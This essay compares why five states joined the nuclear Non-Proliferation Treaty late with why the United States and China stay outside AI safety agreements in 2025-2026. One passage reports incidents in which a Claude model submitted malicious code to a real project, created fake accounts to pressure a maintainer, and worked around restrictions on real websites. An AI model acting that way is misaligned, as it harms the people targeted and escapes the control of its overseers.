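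Pressure doesn't distinguish them very clearly either, partly because the United States had other priorities. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) discusses research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller on American policy towards Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States tried to stop all three from building nuclear weapons and, when this failed, settled for asking them not to test the weapons or reveal that they had them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

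South Africa, Israel and Pakistan therefore had similar understandings with Washington, but only South Africa disarmed. Its regional war had ended, while Israel and Pakistan still had their main rivals. Foreign governments had also demanded that South Africa end apartheid, and they made no comparable demand that Israel or Pakistan change its political system. Security is the clearest difference between the holdouts and the five late joiners, but it is not the only one, so the comparison does not show that South Africa would have kept its bombs if the war had continued.

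India also escaped isolation more easily. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Nuti, one of the reviewers in the forum, points out that after the attacks of September 2001 the Bush administration had more urgent priorities and so made a nuclear agreement with India. A state gains less by joining a treaty if other governments are willing to trade with it anyway.

North Korea did the opposite of the five. It joined in 1985, while they were all still outside, and then built weapons. It didn't accept inspections for more than six years, so during that time it had the standing of a member without the burden. Ford recounts in the *Fletcher Forum* how inspectors caught it violating the treaty. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the decision in June and completed it in January 2003. China then kept the UN Security Council from responding until North Korea tested a nuclear device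 three years later. The treaty's members could not agree on whether it had left, so the chair of their conferences kept its name plate behind the desk.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* defends the treaty's record in this case, arguing that inspections exposed North Korea's violations and gave other governments evidence to act on, though they could not force the country to stay in the treaty. The defence is fair, but a rival deciding whether to join would care most about whether North Korea got the bomb.

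The end of the Cold War made nuclear weapons look unnecessary to South Africa but more useful to North Korea. Verdier notes that Soviet security promises to North Korea became less credible in the late 1980s and that the new Russian government withdrew them in 1991. He thinks this led North Korea to speed up its programme.

### What studies of many countries found

Verdier tested his theory on the dates countries ratified the treaty. He used Cox models, which estimate how a given feature changes the rate at which countries still outside a treaty join it. The models covered 142 to 157 countries, all but six of which had joined. A country in an enduring rivalry with a neighbour joined at a rate 41 per cent lower than a similar country without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. Richer and more populous countries were slower to join, presumably because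 they could more easily afford a bomb.

These results support the security explanation in general, but they are less useful for the five late joiners. Verdier left out the recognised nuclear powers, including France and China. Argentina and Brazil belonged to the Rio Pact, the mutual defence treaty between the United States and Latin America, and membership lowered the rate of joining the NPT by 57 per cent. Verdier admits he has no explanation beyond the region's difficult relationship with Washington.

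The period mattered even more. From 1991 to 2002 the rate of joining was 131 per cent higher than in other years. From 1977 to 1991 it was about half the rate before and after. Verdier attributes the slump to divisions among the countries that sold nuclear technology. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium and wanted strict conditions, but France, West Germany and others were willing to sell the plants. The suppliers' group did not meet for thirteen years. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, in the journal *International Security*, finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel.

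This is a good explanation for Argentina and Brazil, which needed foreign suppliers by 1990. It explains South Africa, France and China less well, because all three had announced their decisions to join before the suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards as a common condition in 1992, and France was one of the suppliers. Verdier is also inconsistent about South Africa, first crediting American diplomacy with an important part in its disarmament, then including it among countries that received no incentives beyond those in the treaty.

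Verdier found no sign that countries joined because many others had. By contrast, Kaplow (2022) argues in *Membership* that governments join when they believe the system works, which they judge by the number of members, the strength of inspections and enforcement, and the history of cooperation. He finds that this belief explains changes in membership over time better than American pressure does, and uses Australia and Switzerland as examples.

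The early 1990s are a difficult case for Kaplow's argument. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a member should have damaged the treaty's reputation, but more countries joined in the years that followed. Kaplow could reply that the tougher inspections and export rules adopted in response restored confidence. That may be true of Argentina and Brazil, but it is harder to believe of China, which announced its decision to join within months of the first discoveries.

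Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar asked in 2004 why some countries signed early and others late. According to O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, they considered a wide range of economic, security and political motives and allowed that these might affect one another. For example, a dangerous neighbourhood might matter less to a country with a defence pact, and industrial development might matter more to one with high energy needs.

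O'Mahoney's own research, based on diplomatic records, shows how much outside pressure can change. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to push other countries to join. To keep China unsure of Japan's intentions, Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify. Five days after India's test in May 1974, Kissinger ordered a review of the policy. American officials then let Japan and Italy believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratifying the treaty. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Japan, Italy and South Korea all ratified within about two years.

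The pressure worked quickly on these three because they depended on the countries applying it. The five late joiners had spent heavily to avoid such dependence. France and China exported nuclear technology themselves, South Africa mined and enriched its own uranium, and Argentina and Brazil had built their own enrichment plants after quarrels with suppliers. By the time supply conditions affected Argentina and Brazil, both were in economic crisis and could no longer afford so much independence.

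Etel Solingen argues that governments have more reason to pursue nuclear weapons when their supporters want to protect domestic industry, and more reason to reassure other countries when their supporters want foreign trade and investment. Menem and Collor fit this theory well, because they wanted foreign investment and jointly accepted inspections. De Klerk, who needed an end to sanctions, fits it too. China does not fit, because it began opening its economy in the late 1970s but gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. India is also an exception, since it liberalised its economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons seven years later.

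Sotomayor (2014), in *Brazil and Mexico in the Nonproliferation Regime*, disputes the theory by comparing two countries with similar economic policies. Both protected domestic industry for decades and built nuclear power stations, but Mexico led the campaign for a nuclear-free Latin America and accepted full safeguards in 1968, thirty years before Brazil joined the NPT. Sotomayor attributes the difference to the power of the armed forces. Brazil's military controlled nuclear policy after the 1964 coup, while Mexican civilians supported the treaties partly to keep soldiers out of politics. He also thinks American policy alienated countries with advanced programmes, such as Brazil. His argument explains why Brazil refused for so long better than it explains why Brazil joined in 1998, since the military had left office thirteen years earlier.

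*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) combines two common views of the treaty, as a bargain that most states accept willingly and as a cartel that the superpowers impose on everyone else. In their model, the superpowers have to cooperate in coercing the few states that would otherwise build weapons, which is feasible only if most states comply without coercion. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

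South Africa is an example of this cooperation. Moscow warned Washington about the Kalahari test site in 1977, and both governments later pressed South Africa's neighbours to join. But Washington also opposed suspending South Africa from the IAEA, and the coercion of the 1970s and 1980s did not stop South Africa from building bombs. Four of the five countries also formally joined after the Soviet Union dissolved. Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, notes that the model assumes two superpowers and leaves open what happens when one is unwilling to enforce the rules or when a rising power such as China does not want to help.

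Nuti objects that the theory ignores wider Cold War politics. Both superpowers overlooked a friendly state's nuclear programme when it suited them. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India could balance China. Nuti is right that this selective enforcement limits the theory, and it may partly explain why the five joined and other countries never did. Superpower cooperation is now weaker. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the system that depended on that cooperation.

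### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

Countries that join the treaty rarely build nuclear weapons, but this does not show that the treaty stops them. A government may join because it has already decided not to build any. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the members are not a random sample of countries.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, explains the difficulty by describing three types of member. The first never wanted the bomb and gives up nothing by joining. The second wants it but joins reluctantly, under pressure or for promised technology, and then finds that inspections stand in the way. The third joins under one government, and a later government regrets it. The three look the same in the data, and the second and third have good reason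 to pretend to be the first.

The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar in the model. They found that the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Of the thirteen quantitative studies they summarised, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed or insignificant results.

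Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model may miss something, such as a government's secret wish for a bomb. Their checks suggest that the omission would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle because no one can assign countries to the treaty at random.

The data are another weakness, because governments hide weapons programmes and researchers have to decide which states had one. Verdier writes that Argentina and Brazil began weapons programmes between 1977 and 1991, but Goldemberg and his co-authors find no evidence that either country had one. So few countries have tried to build the bomb that reclassifying even two of them could change a statistical result.

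The five late joiners are particularly poor evidence that the treaty restrains its members. France and China kept their weapons. South Africa had decided to disarm before it joined, and Argentina and Brazil had already given up the same rights under other agreements. In 1987, P. W. Botha only offered to talk about joining. If he had joined then to avoid suspension from the IAEA, South Africa would have been a case of the second type.

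Joining may still have restrained later governments. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* sets out the argument that membership gives countries more to lose by cheating, and notes that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn. A future Brazilian president who agreed with the minister's 2025 remarks about needing nuclear weapons would face inspectors and the publicity of leaving the treaty. That would give other governments time to respond, though it would not make a bomb impossible.

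Kaplow (2015) suggests looking at which related agreements a state has joined, rather than NPT membership alone. China joined the NPT in 1992 but no export-control group until 1997, while Brazil joined two such groups before the treaty and still refuses the Additional Protocol. These records are better evidence of the two countries' intentions than the dates they joined the NPT.

### Five cases and one shock

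Five cases are too few to separate causes that changed together, and these five were not independent. All five countries made their decisions within nine months. Argentina and Brazil jointly agreed to full safeguards in November 1990. France and South Africa announced in June 1991 that they would join the treaty. France's announcement put pressure on China, which followed in August.

The end of the Cold War affected all five countries at once, reducing several of the threats they faced and leaving the United States freer to concentrate on proliferation. Verdier's list of countries that joined in the 1990s also includes Chile, Tanzania, Zambia and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia, many of which had little or no nuclear industry. Changes inside the five countries cannot explain why so many others joined in the same years. But we cannot tell from Verdier's figure for the period after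 1991 whether these other countries joined because of the end of the Cold War, tighter supply rules or the approaching vote on extending the treaty.

Brazil's delay helps separate some of these causes. By May 1994 the Cold War had been over for several years, nuclear suppliers had tightened their rules, and Brazil had an elected government and inspectors in its plants. It still waited more than four years to join the treaty, until staying out had left it much more isolated.

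## Which AI agreements the leading states have refused, and why

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a government or company may build, and AI has no equivalent of Article II of the NPT, so "holdout" has a weaker meaning here. France and China turned down a finished treaty with legal duties, while the states that lead in AI have mostly declined to sign statements of intent. A government gives up very little by signing such a statement, and its refusal is poor evidence of what it would do if offered a treaty.

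The nearest thing to an exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. It is a human-rights treaty that requires members to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. Companies test and use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so the convention would hardly apply at the stage when a dangerous model first appears.

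The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. China could not sign, so it does not count as a holdout. Only the Council's members, the European Union and the states that had helped to write the text were eligible.

The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and it applies to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe. But it is one bloc's law, so other governments cannot join or refuse it.

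### Who stayed out of what

The United States and China have rarely refused the same text.

| Text or decision | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible to sign |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
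| UN vote appointing a scientific panel on AI | February 2026 | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

About sixty governments signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, a general text about open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government found the text too vague about global governance and wanted more in it on national security.

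A year later, at the next summit in the series, both Washington and Beijing endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sign of growing international engagement, and it did attract more governments than the Paris text. But it was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Earlier the same month, 35 of the 85 governments at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, had signed a declaration on the military use of AI, which is a closer parallel to nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

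The United Nations has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 members. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It still took part in the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July, but sent officials below ministerial rank. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

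The newest text is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026 after talks with heads of government, company executives and researchers. Companies that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to work towards common tests and faster warnings of serious incidents.

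The signatories set no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

The list of signatories has kept changing, and the wording differs between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, dropping the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where the participants agree that results are urgent, but the Canadian text does not.

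The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Three leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, did sign, accepting commitments that their government has not endorsed.

### Washington's reasons

American officials have consistently opposed international control of AI in public. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point in New Delhi, at the summit whose declaration his government endorsed.

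A year later, a White House official said that Washington would press members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). That same month, President Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found this position isolated, even compared with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

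Rivalry with China is the other reason. The administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In that section, it accuses some of those bodies of promoting burdensome rules and letting Chinese companies shape surveillance standards.

The administration also avoids binding rules at home, so its objection is not only to foreign control. Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order explicitly does not create a compulsory licence or permit. In September Trump gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that was mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*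 (2026). Federal testers do have agreements to evaluate models from five large developers, so Washington accepts some testing as long as its own officials do it and the companies consent.

These views may be less settled than they sound. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wants the world to follow its lead on AI but is divided at home.

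The United States does sign agreements that it has drafted itself. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At the partnership's summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

### What Beijing supports and what it has not signed

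China says it wants the United Nations to lead international governance of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backs UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and equal rights for all countries to develop and use the technology. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and barriers created through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase refers mainly to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

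China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the reported founders and notes that no major Western democracy joined. The organisation focuses on training and on access to data and computing power for developing countries, and Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years. Joining does not appear to require a state to accept any limit on the models it builds.

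Brazil and Argentina are on different sides of this divide. Argentina joined Pax Silica in June 2026, three weeks before Brazil helped to found the Chinese organisation. The two groups are not direct rivals, and a country could belong to both, but very few do.

China's absence from the Paris Call and the military declaration is harder to explain than America's, because China claims to favour such cooperation. Part of the reason may be what Chinese officials mean by safety. Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference where Xi presented the new organisation, reports that regulators care mainly about controlling information and that few laboratories give priority to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Graylin expects proposals built around that risk to fail in Beijing, but thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI might succeed. The Paris Call covers both risks.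 Triolo heard a more encouraging comment at the same conference from a leading AI safety researcher, who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

Mistrust is another reason. Chinese participants told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Beijing also does not always follow its own principles. In July 2026, while Xi was praising open AI as a public good, news agencies reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of the country's most advanced models.

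China's diplomats are also selective about which forum they promote. The head of the Chinese delegation at the New Delhi summit spoke in favour of global cooperation and open-source AI but did not mention the planned organisation in Shanghai, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

### Between the two powers

The United States and China have made at least one joint commitment on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not require either country to let the other verify compliance, and it does not cover frontier AI in general.

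Graylin and colleagues thought AI might come up at a meeting between Trump and Xi expected on 24 September 2026. Whether or not it did, the two governments' public positions had not moved closer by November. The signatories of the Paris Call listed a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September among the efforts they were building on, but no understanding between Washington and Beijing. American and Chinese experts meet unofficially, for instance in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, where they can explore ideas before their governments take a position.

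### What is on offer now

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. However, the Paris Call, which France led seven weeks later, cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with approval.

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near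 misses.

Many of the governments in Bridgetown wanted something in return. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Article IV of the NPT similarly offered poorer members help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for accepting the rules.

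Guterres has few ways to get a framework written within a year. The UN dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but its current mandate doesn't cover any later meetings. The scientific panel has three years, but its chairs have declined to recommend policies because they want to keep its evidence out of politics.

Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, though an inspector would struggle to check this last aim. The British AI Security Institute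 is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

Burnham had raised the plan in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). He is also putting the international agreement ahead of a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain will be asking others to accept standards it has not yet made compulsory at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis in Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions within the British government and warnings from technology companies. The most serious obstacle is the United States, which has just spent its own G20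 presidency arguing against new oversight bodies.

### How the objections compare with those of 1968

The argument about sovereignty has changed least. Brazilian legislators attacked inspections as a surrender of national independence, and Kratsios's complaint about centralised control is similar. But the superpowers wrote the NPT, whereas middle-sized powers such as Britain, France and Canada are writing the AI agreements, and the strongest state, the United States, is refusing them. None of these middle-sized powers has the influence over Washington that Washington had over the countries that bought its nuclear fuel.

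Fear of helping a rival appears in both periods. In 1968 the worry was that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. American officials now worry more that rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies caught up. This is closer to India's position towards China than to that of any of the five late joiners. But a limit on frontier AI, unlike the NPT, could apply equally to both rivals. American officials would then mainly fear that China would cheat, and some Chinese experts fear the same of the United States.

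China's complaint about monopolies sounds much like the one it made against the NPT. Both times, China spoke for the countries left out while belonging to the small group that had the technology. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the same concentration in advanced chips.

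Unlike the NPT, no AI agreement divides states into two classes. The inequality in AI comes from money, talent and American export controls, and China's grievance is closer to the one Argentina and Brazil had against the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A future treaty could easily create two classes, for instance by allowing existing frontier developers to continue and prohibiting new ones, and the charge of discrimination made against the NPT in 1968 would then fully apply.

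In 1968 governments controlled nuclear weapons, and the objections to the treaty came only from them. Today private companies build the frontier models, and they disagree with one another, as the absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call suggests. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to impose it on companies that had already shown they did not want a voluntary version.

The earlier refusals were also more specific, because those states were responding to a treaty text. Brazil objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, and South Africa to inspectors in its enrichment plant. Britain's AI compact still has only four broad aims, and American officials are rejecting the idea of global governance of AI before anyone has drafted its terms.

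## What would bring an AI holdout into an agreement

If governments write a binding treaty on frontier AI, it will probably start without the United States, China or both. The US government objects to the idea of such a treaty, and China has so far signed only texts that put no limit on its models. The changes that preceded the five countries' entry into the NPT in the 1990s give some idea of what might later persuade the United States or China to join. Each change has a counterpart in AI, though several are weak. A government's fear of its own AI systems is perhaps the most promising reason to join, but it hardly figured in the nuclear cases.

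### Security, and fear of one's own systems

Better security mattered most to South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, the three late joiners that had something to give up, but peace alone was not enough to make any of them join.

The direct counterpart would be for Washington to stop worrying about Chinese models, or Beijing about American ones, and there is little sign of either. In November 2026, after returning from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls that Monday, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing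 power.

A government might also join because it comes to see its own AI systems as the danger. De Klerk is the nearest precedent, because he inherited an arsenal that he considered a burden. But he was thinking of the damage the bombs did to South Africa's foreign relations, and nobody in his government worried that a bomb might act on its own.

In 2026 both official testers and laboratories reported AI systems doing roughly that. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, described a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, found that no harm resulted. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions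 in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Neither report describes much damage, and a government could treat these incidents as faults that better engineering will fix. Congress has still taken notice of such incidents. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, linked new proposals from both parties to growing concern that developers were losing control of frontier models.

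The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, though *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

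If two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third could too, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". This could be a reason for an agreement, since both governments would want warning before a model that can break common ciphers became widely available. But it is also a reason to stay ahead, because the country that finds a weakness first can repair its own systems and perhaps read other people's messages. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. South Africa's bombs lost their value as the threat receded, whereas a model that breaks ciphers becomes more valuable as it becomes more alarming.

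A government that fears its own AI laboratories may not seek a treaty. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons on its own, and the United States could restrain American AI companies by law without China's consent. The United States would need an agreement only if it thought Chinese systems could do the same kind of harm.

### A new government

Among the late joiners, only the states with something to give up changed leaders before joining. The United States would have a lot to give up under a limit on frontier AI, so if it followed the same pattern, it would need a new president, or a real change of mind by the current one, before it joined.

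The United States elected a new Congress in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports one response to the elections, a call to regulate the AI industry and pause advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill along these lines, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

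More modest bills have a better chance. LaCasse reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill in September with two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, who was then majority leader. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, found Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their own bill. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone, and Roll Call (2026), in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, blamed the lack of consensus partly on Trump's opposition to regulation.

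That opposition has outlasted the elections. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that prefers light rules, but this point holds whatever one's politics. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. It did so in 1986 to impose sanctions on South Africa, so an override is possible when enough of the president's own party agrees.

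Even then, a law would not bring the United States into an international agreement. Presidents negotiate treaties, the Senate can only approve or reject what they submit, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Until then, Congress could help most by requiring tests and incident reports at home, which would make it easier for the next president to join. The next president may also be more worried about China than Trump is.

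In China, where no election could change the policy, the reversal on the NPT began with specialists inside the government. The same could happen with AI if today's specialists persuaded the leadership that China had more to fear from an uncontrolled system, its own or an American one, than from limits on AI. Chinese regulators care so much about controlling information that they would probably change their minds faster after a Chinese model escaped their control than in response to any argument.

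China's official language is already favourable. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is weak evidence of what China would accept, because in the 1980s Chinese officials said they did not encourage proliferation while China continued to help Pakistan's bomb programme.

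### The cost of being the last one outside

When France announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT, China faced being the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty. Until then, each country's absence had made the other's less conspicuous.

The United States and China now shield each other from criticism in the same way. Neither has signed the Paris Call, so neither is the last major power outside it. If one signed a serious agreement, the other would look much worse. China seems to understand this. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. So far Beijing has not had to give up anything to take this position, and an agreement with inspectors would show how serious it is.

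The comparison is weakest for the United States. Isolation hurt the five late joiners because they needed something from other governments, such as Japanese aid for China or foreign investment for Argentina. Few governments are in a position to stop buying American AI in protest. In this respect the United States looks more like India, which found willing trading partners without joining the treaty, than like any country that joined.

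### Rules already followed

Every late joiner except China was already doing what the NPT required by the time it joined. AI companies could likewise be meeting an agreement's requirements before their governments join, because the European Union regulates foreign companies that sell in Europe. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August. A company that already gives European officials access to its models would lose little if the United States joined an agreement with similar tests.

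American companies also accept some federal testing at home. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release and report the results to the government. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would probably require similar testing and reporting.

But the American practices are voluntary, and some lawyers argue that the European law's exemption for research covers companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses had not been released, and a treaty that left out internal models would miss the most capable ones.

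Following the rules lowers the price of joining, but as France's long wait showed, a government still needs a reason to act.

### Two rivals checking each other

Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors in 1991, years before either joined the treaty. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they are far from agreeing to inspections.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed on new boards for trade and investment, which do not seem to cover AI or advanced chips, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy research group. *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that by September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did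 not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry described a first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks.

The Washington summit closed without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November, and a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese version). They could not agree on what to call the subject, but their versions matched in substance, which matters more. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese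 government on an AI dialogue.

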